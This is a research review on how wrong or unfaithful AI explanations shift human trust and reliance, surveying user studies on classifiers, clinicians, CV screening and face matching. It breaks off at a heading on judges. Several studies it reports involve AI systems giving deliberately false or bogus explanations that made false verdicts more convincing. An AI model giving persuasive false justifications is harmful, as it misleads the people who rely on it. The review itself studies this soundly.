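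The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the fidelity of its explanations did. Without explanations, trust was one point lower for the worst classifier than for the best, and no version of a less accurate classifier was trusted more than any version of a more accurate one. But participants had already read and labelled the tweets, so they could spot most of the mistakes. A judge cannot tell at a hearing whether a defendant will be rearrested, so a strange explanation might have more influence in court than it did in this experiment.

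### Reported trust and behaviour

Papenmeier and colleagues found that reported trust did not match behaviour when people used the 97 percent classifier. The group given no explanation reported the most trust, but gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one at a rate of only 0.06, compared with 0.17 for the group shown random words and 0.36 for the group shown faithful words.

These rates are based on very few decisions, because each person had only about one chance to follow the accurate classifier into a mistake. The 0.36 therefore represents perhaps a dozen changed labels, and the 0.06 about two. With the 76 percent classifier, which made three or four mistakes per person, the rate was between 0.11 and 0.13 whatever the explanation. The researchers describe their behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable, and say the measure needs validation.

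Random words also affected how often people changed their own labels when using the 76 percent classifier. When people had mislabelled a tweet and the classifier was right, they switched to its label 33 percent of the time without an explanation and 19 percent of the time with random words. When they and the classifier had made the same mistake, they corrected it 5 percent of the time without an explanation and 19 percent of the time with random words. The distrust may have led people to reject some good advice and to catch some errors. Whether that helps overall depends on how often the system is right.

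*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, also found only a weak link between reported trust and behaviour. Its 298 participants used an AI adviser to judge whether university students would graduate or drop out. The correlation between their reported trust and how often they agreed with the adviser was 0.25, so differences in trust accounted for about 6 percent of the differences in agreement. A drop in reported trust therefore does not show that people will use a system less.

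### Meaningless boxes on cats and dogs

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a poor explanation changes people's estimate of a system's accuracy. Sixty students saw 40 pictures that a system had supposedly labelled as cats or dogs. The labels were right 95 percent of the time for half the students and 70 percent for the rest. One group saw red boxes over features such as the animal's eyes, ears and snout, a second saw boxes over the background or a nondescript patch of fur, and a third saw no boxes.

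The students then looked at 50 new pictures, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the system would classify each one correctly. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly more failures than either other group. They also gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy, as a percentage, than students who had seen no boxes.

This is good evidence that distrust can spread from an explanation to a system, because the new pictures had no explanations for students to dislike. But the students' pessimism may have been reasonable. A classifier that recognised dogs by the grass behind them would probably fail on a cat in a garden, even if it had done well so far. Someone who believed the boxes would have good reason to expect errors, just as Ribeiro and colleagues had reason to worry about a classifier that relied on message headers.

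Nourani and colleagues used no real model but chose the labels and drew the boxes by hand, so the boxes could not be faithful or unfaithful to a model's reasoning. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when reasoning looks bad, as it would in a faithful explanation of a bad model.

They conclude that understanding how a system reasons matters more for trust than its past results. This seems to contradict the finding about tweets, where accuracy mattered most. But the study cannot show which of the two matters more, because they analysed the difference between the accuracy students estimated and the accuracy those students had seen. Subtracting the observed accuracy removes much of its effect on the estimates.

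Students who saw meaningful boxes did not give higher estimates than students who saw no boxes. Similarly, none of the explanations in the tweet experiment raised reported trust above the level without an explanation. In both studies, however, poor explanations lowered people's opinion of the system.

### Swapped explanations for cooking videos

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, tested unfaithful explanations of a real system. They had 160 online workers answer 20 yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether the person cut an orange on a plate. The system's answers were right for 16 of the 20 questions. Its explanations marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions, objects and places the system had detected there. One group saw these explanations, a second saw explanations the system had produced for other questions,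 a third saw only the system's answers, and a fourth worked without AI.

People with swapped explanations agreed with the system less often than people with the right explanations or with none. The swapped explanations also led them to make more mistakes than every other group, including people who had no AI, even though the system was right 80 percent of the time. People with the right explanations made the fewest mistakes.

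Participants rated the swapped explanations as less useful, but the study found no significant difference between the groups in how accurate they thought the system was. It also found no significant difference when participants predicted whether the system would answer new questions correctly. Participants had seen the right answer after every question, so they had plenty of evidence about the system's accuracy.

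Nourani and colleagues interpret the lower agreement as a loss of trust, but the explanations may instead have sent people to the wrong part of the video. Someone who watches the wrong ten seconds will not see the orange and may answer no, without thinking any less of the system. This would explain why agreement fell while estimates of accuracy did not. Similarly, if a heat map on an X-ray marks the wrong part of the lung, a doctor might find nothing there and dismiss a correct warning. Telling the doctor that the system is accurate would not fully solve the problem, because the doctor would still be looking in the wrong place.

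### Does distrust spread to the system?

Researchers have to ask about the explanation and the system separately to find out whether distrust spreads from one to the other. Papenmeier and colleagues measured trust only in the system. Nourani and colleagues asked about both in their two studies, but used different questions for each. For example, they asked how well a box explained a label and how often the system was right.

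Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, asked the same question about both. They told 57 psychology students at Cardiff University that an AI could predict almost perfectly which region a wine came from, using seven measurements such as alcohol and colour intensity. The students tried to match its predictions. Some had the help of a surrogate model, a decision tree with one, two or three levels of questions, and others had no tree. The students with a tree rated their trust in the AI and in the tree on a nine-point scale at three stages:

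| When students gave the ratings | Correlation between trust in the tree and trust in the AI | Variation shared by the two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| After first seeing the tree | 0.46 | 21% |
| After practice with feedback | 0.60 | 36% |
| After a test without feedback | 0.74 | 55% |

The more the students used the tree, the more closely their opinions of the tree and the AI matched. This is consistent with distrust of an explanation spreading to the system. But a correlation cannot show which opinion influenced the other, and some students may have been more trusting in general.

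The comparison between trees is better evidence, because the AI was the same for everyone. Students with deeper trees trusted both the tree and the AI more. Students with a tree of one or two levels trusted the AI less than students who had no tree, although the paper reports no statistical test of that difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an explanation that is too simple may be worse for trust than no explanation.

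It is less clear that fidelity caused the difference. A deeper tree can usually imitate a black box more closely, but students predicted the wines about equally well with all three trees, so even the one-level tree must have been fairly accurate. Students also took roughly three times as long to decide with the three-level tree as with the one-level tree, and the researchers suggest that students may have rated the AI more highly to justify the extra effort. The one-level tree may also have seemed incomplete rather than wrong.

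### Unfaithful explanations that looked reasonable

In the studies so far, participants usually had some sign that the explanation was poor. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, removed most of those signs. They asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last, then showed them the guesses of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also received a paragraph by ChatGPT that justified each guess with a randomly chosen line from the lyrics. These "bogus explanations" were unrelated to how the guesses were made.

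Some paragraphs mentioned the singer's delivery, although participants knew that the AI had supposedly worked only from the artist, the country and the lyrics. Nobody commented on this. Of the 23 people who gave an opinion, most found the explanations at least somewhat plausible.

Seven of the 40 people given explanations switched to the AI's guess at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. People given explanations were also more sceptical that the AI could pick the next winner, but they reported more trust in it (a median of −0.22 against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2). None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The study found no clear loss of trust, but it was too small to rule one out. Other experiments have found that convincing wrong explanations can lead people to agree.

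*Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, seems to provide stronger evidence against Rudin's prediction. The researchers asked 30 people to predict students' grades with the help of feature lists in the style of LIME or SHAP. Some lists were edited to match the inputs that mattered most to the model (high fidelity), and others to differ from them substantially (low fidelity). On the researchers' measure of "behaviour-based trust", low-fidelity lists scored higher than no list and about the same as high-fidelity ones.

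But the measure of trust was the share of people's decisions that were appropriate, so a person who correctly rejected bad advice would score as more trusting than one who followed it. The result may show that even inaccurate lists helped people with the task, but it does not show that the lists made people trust the model.

The same study's questionnaire, which asked whether people trusted "the ML explanation system", found no significant differences in trust. That phrase could mean the model, the explanation or both, and participants answered the questions even after tasks in which they had seen no explanation. The study therefore cannot show whether people distrusted the low-fidelity lists but still trusted the model.

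### How trust changes over repeated errors

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people to rate their trust after each of 40 questions. Unlike a single rating at the end, repeated ratings can show whether trust fell early and recovered or was still falling. A language model had written an explanation for every answer, and 30 of the answers were wrong. The questions came in random order, so some people saw several wrong answers in a row.

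Trust fell gradually when people detected one wrong explanation after another, and it recovered over a run of correct ones. But each trust rating depended mostly on the current explanation and little on earlier questions. Participants' overall trust in AI was about the same after the study as before, although a minority trusted it less.

This suggests that most people treat a bad explanation as a problem with one answer and do not immediately give up on the system. In the cooking-video study, for example, participants disliked the swapped explanations but did not lower their estimates of the system's accuracy. The students who saw meaningless boxes on images of cats and dogs, however, did generalise from the bad explanations to the whole system. This may be because a box on the background suggests a faulty method that will cause more mistakes, whereas an explanation that belongs to another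 question looks like an isolated error.

In the study by Fan and colleagues, wrong explanations always came with wrong answers, so people may have lost trust because of the answers. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to show people a series of right answers with wrong explanations and measure trust after each one.

Repeated exposure to misleading explanations may also make people ignore explanations altogether. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared explanations that always appeared with explanations that appeared only when a user's trust was low. In one task, people with low trust rejected good advice more often if they always saw explanations than if they saw none. The researchers suspect that these users had seen so many misleading explanations that they stopped finding any of them credible. If so, wrong explanations can do harm even when they don't change trust in the system,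 because users may ignore a later explanation that would have helped them. In two other tasks, however, constant explanations helped people whose trust was low.

Trust may be harder to recover outside an experiment. Most of these studies took less than an hour, and participants saw the next case within minutes. In the cooking-video study, they also learned the right answer each time. A judge who finds a false reason on a risk printout may not see another printout for days, and may wait two years to learn whether the score was right.

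## Experiments in which wrong explanations won agreement

A wrong explanation that looks right may earn a system more trust than it deserves, the opposite of the effect Rudin and Páez expect. Psychologists had reason to suspect this long before explainable AI. In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone approach people at a university photocopier and ask to go first. When the person wanted to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60 percent agreed. Adding "because I'm in a rush" raised agreement to 94 percent. Adding "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier, raised it to 93 percent.

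The empty reason no longer raised agreement when the favour was larger. For twenty pages, 24 percent agreed without a reason, 24 percent with the empty one and 42 percent with the real one. People seem to respond to the mere form of a reason when agreeing is little trouble for them, and to attend to its content when it is more trouble. That is only partly reassuring for courts, because accepting a bad risk score mostly harms the defendant, not the judge.

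Software can produce the same effect. *Explanations considered harmful*, by Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, cites a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues, which found that explanations that looked like justifications but gave no useful information produced about as much trust as real ones. Those explanations contained nothing false, but later experiments tested some that did.

### False reasons for false answers

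In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how much more convincing a false verdict becomes when an AI gives a false explanation for it. They had 1,192 Americans rate 20 statements each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict on the statement and could revise their rating. About half the participants judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

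A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation moved the ratings a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the wrong direction, increasing both effects by over 40 percent.

Personal qualities did little to protect people from wrong explanations. People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not measurably harder to mislead. People who said they knew a lot about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more when the AI explained them.

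Danry and colleagues found that belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid, but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. They call an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the verdict. One invalid explanation defended a headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour with a different name, which could be real even if the headline were false.

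The researchers generated several explanations for each statement and kept the best, so the experiment shows how persuasive a well-chosen falsehood can be, not how persuasive a system's ordinary mistakes are. The trivia half is also less reliable than the headline half. One of the paper's examples treats the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true and labels the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, even though black boxes are bright orange.

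Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used more typical output from ChatGPT. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, along with responses from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong without help. When Theta's response had no links to sources, participants agreed with it this often:

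| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Theta was right** | 67% | 78% |
| **Theta was wrong** | 78% | 83% |

Explanations also made people more confident in their answers and less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65 percent of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with only 28 percent when it gave an explanation. A false explanation may therefore do some of its harm by discouraging people from asking questions that would have exposed it.

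Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 70 percent of these answers, compared with 83 percent when the explanation was consistent and 73 percent when there was none. The contradictions cancelled the extra agreement that an explanation usually brought, but people still accepted most of the answers. Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in three particular questions rather than planting them, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

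In a 2024 experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues, 162 people used an unreliable system for a task in which they had almost no way to check the answers. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported more trust than those who saw only the system's predictions, and they changed their own answers to match the system's more often.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust a bail model that used race and gender if they saw a misleading explanation that left both out.

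### Low scores for job applicants

In most of these experiments, people would have needed outside knowledge to catch the false explanation. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues supplied that knowledge in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026). In their study, 218 people read six CVs for a job as an insurance and finance clerk and rated each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100 percent. Each CV came with an algorithm's score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40 percent too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score.

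The researchers wanted the charts to help people catch the bad scores. When they lowered a score, they lowered the bars too, so that anyone who compared the chart with the CV could find the mistake. In one chart, an applicant was marked down for grades and English, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English.

The charts had the opposite effect. Participants who saw them stayed significantly closer to the bad scores than those who saw none, while for accurate scores the charts made no significant difference. On average, participants' ratings differed from the bad scores by 27 points and from the accurate ones by 15, so people did notice that something was wrong.

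The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. Whether a person saw charts accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in how far people moved from the bad scores. While writing the paper, the researchers adopted the hypothesis that charts would make bad scores more surprising, but they found no evidence for it. However, they had noted before collecting data that explanations might convince people without informing them. Another caution is that "accurate" meant close to the average rating that six graduate students in organisational psychology had given the applicants beforehand.

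People shown charts did not report more trust in the algorithm or rate it as more competent, but they felt they understood it better (3.0 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). Researchers who relied on a trust questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect. About 40 percent of the participants had experience selecting applicants, and the researchers found no sign that this experience changed the result.

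### False reasons for correct answers

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, isolated the effect of wrong explanations by making the advice correct every time. They asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person classified six buildings alone, then twelve under one of four conditions, then six more alone. The conditions were no help, advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same advice with a correct explanation, and the same advice with an incorrect explanation.

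The incorrect explanations described features of a different architectural style. In an example from the 2024 preprint of *Don’t be Fooled*, the correct explanation for a Georgian building mentions its evenly spaced sash windows and doorway with classical columns. The incorrect one mentions strong vertical lines and geometric forms, which are more typical of Art Deco. The researchers left out features that people could reject just by looking at the picture, but participants could open a description of the three styles to check the explanation.

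At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored their answers for accuracy. The results, in percent, were:

| Kind of help | Buildings right before | Right with help | Right afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 54.2 | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
| **Advice only** | 51.7 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| **Advice and correct explanation** | 58.8 | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
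| **Advice and incorrect explanation** | 52.1 | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |

While they had help, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones, but not significantly worse than people given advice alone. The advice was always right, so each mistake meant rejecting it. Incorrect explanations therefore did not increase agreement with the advice in this experiment.

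The paper's abstract says that incorrect explanations also damaged people's skill after the AI was gone, but the results do not establish this. The nine-point gap between the two groups with explanations was not statistically significant, and the group with correct explanations had started almost seven points ahead. The preprint cited this gap as support for the claim, but the published results section does not. The evidence is stronger that incorrect explanations affected what people thought they had learned, since their descriptions of the styles were significantly worse than those of people who had received only advice. A judge who repeatedly saw a false reason beside accurate risk scores might likewise learn a mistaken idea of what predicts reoffending and apply it in cases without the tool.

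Cabitza and colleagues also paired correct advice with bad reasons, in an experiment with 22 students on a master's course in AI. The students solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated ChatGPT, which was right about 13 of them but gave misleading explanations for six of those 13. In one puzzle, the word "flowers" was the odd one out because the others were names of flowers. The simulated ChatGPT's answer was correct, but its explanation was that the other words were colours.

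Students did significantly worse when correct advice came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one, but they were not significantly less confident. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the explanations satisfied the students, who then failed to check the advice. But students who accepted the advice without checking it would have been right, so it is more likely that the misleading explanations led some students to reject it. The researchers also found that misleading explanations went with a stronger tendency to keep one's first answer, which is consistent with this.

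The misleading explanations harmed weaker students most. This only hints that knowledge protects people, because there were so few participants and students were classed as weak by their accuracy in the experiment itself. The bird-identification study by Morrison and colleagues adds some support. *Don't Be Fooled*, by Spitzer and colleagues, summarizes it as showing that incorrect explanations can deceive people who know nothing about the subject. *Imperfections of XAI*, also by Spitzer and colleagues, points out that an ornithologist knows things about a bird's habitat and migration that a beginner doesn't. The same false explanation may therefore look wrong to the ornithologist and reasonable to the beginner.

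### Why an average does not show calibrated trust

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, seem more encouraging. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies in 2025 and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. Felix Haag found in the same year that AI advice with explanations improved people's performance on classification tasks, but that the explanations were not the main reason. In the building experiment, too, advice alone raised people's scores from 61 to 88 percent, and correct explanations added less than five points.

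A positive correlation shows that people tend to trust explained systems more, but not that their trust is calibrated. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the system is right in a share $a$ of cases. An explanation raises agreement by $R$ when the system is right and by $W$ when it is wrong. The share of correct decisions then changes by

$$\Delta C = aR - (1-a)W$$

Imagine an explanation that raises agreement by 10 points regardless of whether the system is right:

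| System is right in | Change in agreement | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of cases | +10 points | +8 points |
| 50% of cases | +10 points | 0 |
| 30% of cases | +10 points | −4 points |

Agreement rises by the same amount in every row, so a study that measured only agreement could not distinguish the helpful case from the harmful one. Even in the first row, the explanation does not help people tell good advice from bad. If people accepted half of the system's mistakes before, they now accept 60 percent. The gain occurs only because the system is usually right, and telling people to follow it more often might have worked just as well.

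Kim and colleagues' results show that explanations can increase overreliance while improving decisions overall. Explanations raised agreement with Theta by 11.0 points when it was right and by 4.6 when it was wrong. Since Theta was right half the time, the share of correct decisions rose by 3.2 points. The researchers reported no significant difference between the two increases, so the results are not good evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

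In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Among people with no experience of AI who read explanations in text form, participants switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the AI disagreed with them, 77 percent gave up a wrong answer and 73 percent gave up a right one. These figures describe one small subgroup, and the researchers did not test the difference. Even so, this kind of explanation would have scored well on a measure of trust.

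### Whether people could see the error

Some wrong explanations lower trust and others raise it. A possible reason is that people lose trust only when they can see that the explanation is wrong. The main experiments can be sorted accordingly:

| Experiment | What was wrong with the explanation | Could users see the error? | Effect on trust or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier and colleagues, tweets | Random words highlighted | Yes | Reported trust fell for the 76% classifier |
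| Nourani and colleagues, cats and dogs | Boxes over background or plain fur | Yes | Expected accuracy fell |
| Nourani and colleagues, cooking videos | Belonged to another question | Yes | Agreement fell, but estimates of accuracy did not |
| Cabitza and colleagues, puzzles | Bad reason for a right answer | Yes, by working through the puzzle | People rejected more good advice than with good explanations |
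| Kim and colleagues, contradictory explanations | Conflicted with its own answer | Yes | Agreement with wrong answers was 70%, against 73% without an explanation |
| Hunsicker and colleagues, job applicants | Misjudged the CV | Yes, by checking the CV | People stayed closer to bad scores, but reported no more trust |
| Spitzer and colleagues, buildings | Described another style | Only by opening a description of the styles | Agreement with right advice was about the same as without an explanation |
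| Spillner and colleagues, Eurovision | Unrelated to how the guess was made | Hardly | No clear change |
| Danry and colleagues, headlines | False reason for a false verdict | Mostly only with outside knowledge | Belief moved further towards the false verdict |
| Kim and colleagues, consistent explanations | False reason for a wrong answer | Only with outside knowledge or a source | Agreement with wrong answers was 83%, against 73% without an explanation |
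| Sadeghi and colleagues | Potentially misleading | Hardly | Trust and agreement rose |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani, bail | Left out race and gender | No | Experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model |

The results conflict mostly because the errors were easier to see in some cases than in others. When people could not easily see the error, trust or agreement rose in four of the six cases and did not clearly fall in any. When they could see it, wrong explanations usually lowered trust or agreement, or at least won no extra agreement, with the job applicants as the exception.

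This pattern would be more convincing if someone had predicted it, because a neat division is easier to find among results that are already known. The experiments also measured different things. Comparisons within a single experiment are stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues found less agreement when an explanation contradicted itself, and Danry and colleagues found less belief in false headlines when an explanation was illogical. Participants could have spotted both flaws without special knowledge.

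Hunsicker and colleagues' participants could have spotted the errors in the charts too, but many may not have looked. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of their explanations, and 87 percent of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 45 percent of cases, and took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read the explanation closely. A judge who already expects a high score may not read its explanation closely either.

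Inattention may explain the exception, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If an error counts as visible only when people notice it, one can say that nobody noticed whenever trust doesn't fall. Researchers could avoid this by asking one group to look for errors in the explanations, and then giving the same explanations to a second group that has to make decisions. If the first group easily found errors that did not lower the second group's trust, visibility would not be enough to explain the results.

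People may instead respond to whether an explanation supports the advice. The low bars on the applicants' charts were wrong, but they matched the low scores. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that a number on the screen can draw people's judgments towards it, and the bars may have given people further reason to stay close to the score. Random words on a tweet, a box on the grass behind a dog and a marker on the wrong part of a video did not support the advice, and Theta's figures for Brazil were evidence against its answer. This account explains the applicant results better than visibility does, but it does not easily explain the results of Cabitza and colleagues' puzzles, where the bad reasons supported the right answers and students still did worse.

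Most of these experiments cannot separate the two accounts, because the errors people could see were usually also the ones that failed to support the advice. The accounts lead to different predictions for a judge who sees a printout listing five prior arrests beside a high risk score when the defendant's file shows three. The judge can find the error, but the false number supports the score. If visibility matters most, the error should make the judge more suspicious, whereas if support matters most, the judge may follow the score more closely, as people did with the job applicants.

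Now suppose the file does show three arrests, and the printout gives them as the reason for a score that the tool calculated mainly from age. The arrests support the score, and nothing in the file shows that it was based mainly on something else. Both accounts predict that the judge will accept the explanation. Rudin has good reason to say that people should be wary of such explanations, but these experiments suggest that they usually won't be.

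## How doctors, forensic examiners, judges and jurors respond

Professional knowledge should help people catch explanations that misstate the facts. It should help much less with unfaithful explanations, because doctors and lawyers cannot work out what a model computed from their knowledge of medicine or law. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, professional knowledge may even have made the legal experts easier to mislead. They presumably knew that a bail model should not use race or gender, so an explanation that left both out would have looked right to them.

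Lakkaraju and Bastani tested a misleading explanation on professionals. Most researchers who study professionals have varied something else, such as whether the AI's advice was right or came with an explanation.

### Doctors

Explanations usually seem to raise doctors' trust in AI or leave it unchanged. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies that measured this effect on practising clinicians, selected from 778 screened articles. Trust rose in five of them and did not change significantly in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were.

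The ten studies are weak evidence, though. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in every one, and some included only 10 or 13 physicians. A larger one, with 295 physicians, measured whether they intended to use the AI, not whether they followed its advice about a patient. The search ended in March 2023, before most research on explanations written by language models. The count also doesn't show whether the doctors' trust was calibrated.

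A trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023 came closer to answering that. Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from case histories and chest X-rays. For some patients the clinicians saw predictions from a standard AI model. For others the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time, and the predictions changed that by this many percentage points:

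| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted features unrelated to the disease, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age. This could have helped clinicians catch the fault, but most of the harm from the biased models remained, and the small improvement was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore evidence that doctors overlook explanations that reveal a model's bad reasoning, though it did not test explanations that hide it.

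Heat maps also added little when the AI's predictions helped doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's predictions, then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 to 88.5 percent, but the gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because the neurosurgeons went through the conditions in sequence.

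The same review rated only eight of its studies, about 16 percent, as having a low risk of bias. The most rigorous of the eight compared three kinds of explanation on 118 people and found that counterfactuals produced more trust than the other two. Those people were not medical experts, so the result is weak evidence of how doctors respond.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases that combined text and images. The researchers varied the help the radiologists got from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was a diagnosis alone, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Any false reasoning came from GPT-4 itself, so the errors are realistic. But bad reasoning will often come with a wrong diagnosis, which makes it hard to separate the effects of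 the two.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used a design that can separate the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of its explanation. Clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the AI's dose, then saw the same dose with reasons. In ten cases, the researchers had shuffled the reasons without telling the clinicians. For instance, the contribution of a patient's morning blood sugar might appear beside the patient's weight.

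This is the right sort of test, but it used only ten cases. The researchers also scored clinicians on a mixture of accuracy and confidence, so a clinician who stayed accurate but became less sure could get the same score as one who made a worse decision. Experts had checked that none of the shuffled reasons could fit a rare but real patient, which made the errors easier for a knowledgeable clinician to spot than plausible but unfaithful reasons would be.

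### Forensic examiners

The most direct evidence on forensic examiners comes from face matching, or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024) compared 28 professionals, most of them forensic facial examiners, with 28 novices of similar age and the same mix of men and women. Each participant judged 40 pairs of photographs. After each judgment, they saw an AI's label, "same" or "different", with no explanation. They then rated their trust in the label from 0 to 100 and judged the pair again. Half the labels were wrong, and participants knew only that the AI's reliability was unknown.

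| | Accuracy with right labels | Accuracy with wrong labels | Trust in right labels | Trust in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Professionals** | 95.4% | 71.8% | 55 | 35 |
| **Novices** | 87.5% | 68.2% | 72 | 52 |

Wrong labels lowered the professionals' accuracy by 24 points and the novices' by 19. The professionals were significantly more accurate than the novices when the labels were right, but not when the labels were wrong. The same photographs appeared with both right and wrong labels, so harder photographs do not explain the drop.

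Professionals and novices both trusted the wrong labels about 20 points less than the right ones. But they rated each label just after reaching their own decision, so a low rating may mean only that they disagreed with it. Despite their lower trust in wrong labels, professionals still changed to a wrong answer on about 9 percent of pairs showing different people and 15 percent of pairs showing the same person. Novices did so only slightly more often.

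Half the labels in Ng's study were wrong, so participants had plenty of reason to be suspicious. Users of a good system rarely see an error and may be less careful. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, cite an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people relied on the AI more after a round in which all its answers were right, and then made more mistakes when it was wrong. They also cite research in which experienced passport officers were not necessarily better than the general public at matching faces, so a job title is an imperfect sign of skill.

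Kokje and colleagues ran their own experiments on students and online participants, not examiners, using a face-matching system that was right about 93 percent of the time. In one experiment, they told people that the system was 95 percent accurate, told them it was 70 percent accurate, or gave no figure. People performed about equally well in all three conditions. This suggests that an error rate alone may not be enough for users to judge how much to rely on a system, though the figures were fictitious and the system was the same throughout.

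In another experiment, 75 people saw either a label alone or a label with a similarity rating. The system measured the distance between two faces and labeled them a match if the similarity was at least 60 percent. The rating was faithful because it determined the label, but it did not show which features the system had compared. People who saw the rating were about one percent more accurate and felt more certain, but they were no better at rejecting wrong labels.

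The ratings for wrong labels were mostly close to the 60 percent cut-off. This could have warned users to doubt the system, but only those who knew the cut-off would recognise 61 percent as nearly a tie. Ng also found that adding such scores to wrong labels did not help people calibrate their trust.

Explanations might help more when they point to something the user can check. *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studies TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts identify the hotel in a photograph connected with human trafficking. Some participants could open a heat map of the regions that made the software rate two rooms as similar. One map in the paper highlights the decorative scarves on two beds, but the scarves have different stripes, so a careful user could reject the match.

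The heat maps had no effect on accuracy or confidence. The 54 participants came from a college campus. Wazzan and colleagues excluded nine of them from the analysis, including seven who could open the maps but never did, which left 19 people with heat maps and 26 without. A comparison that small could easily miss a modest benefit. Participants who knew more about AI did better at the task but used the maps less.

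None of these experiments tested firearms, fingerprint or DNA examiners. For firearms, *Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)* (Krishnan and Hofmann, 2021) proposes a design to make bullet-matching software easier to check. A gun barrel scratches a fired bullet in several bands, often six. An examiner lines up one band from each bullet under a microscope, then turns both bullets together to see whether the other pairs also match. If software follows the same steps and scores each pair, the examiner can compare each score with what the microscope shows.

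Krishnan and Hofmann think ordinary explanations are not enough, because a firearms examiner may read every part of one without knowing how the parts lead to the final result. They also say that examiners tend to distrust statistical models, since few have much statistical training. If they are right, a wrong explanation might confirm an examiner's doubts about the software, whereas participants in the face-matching experiments often made mistakes by following the AI.

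### Judges

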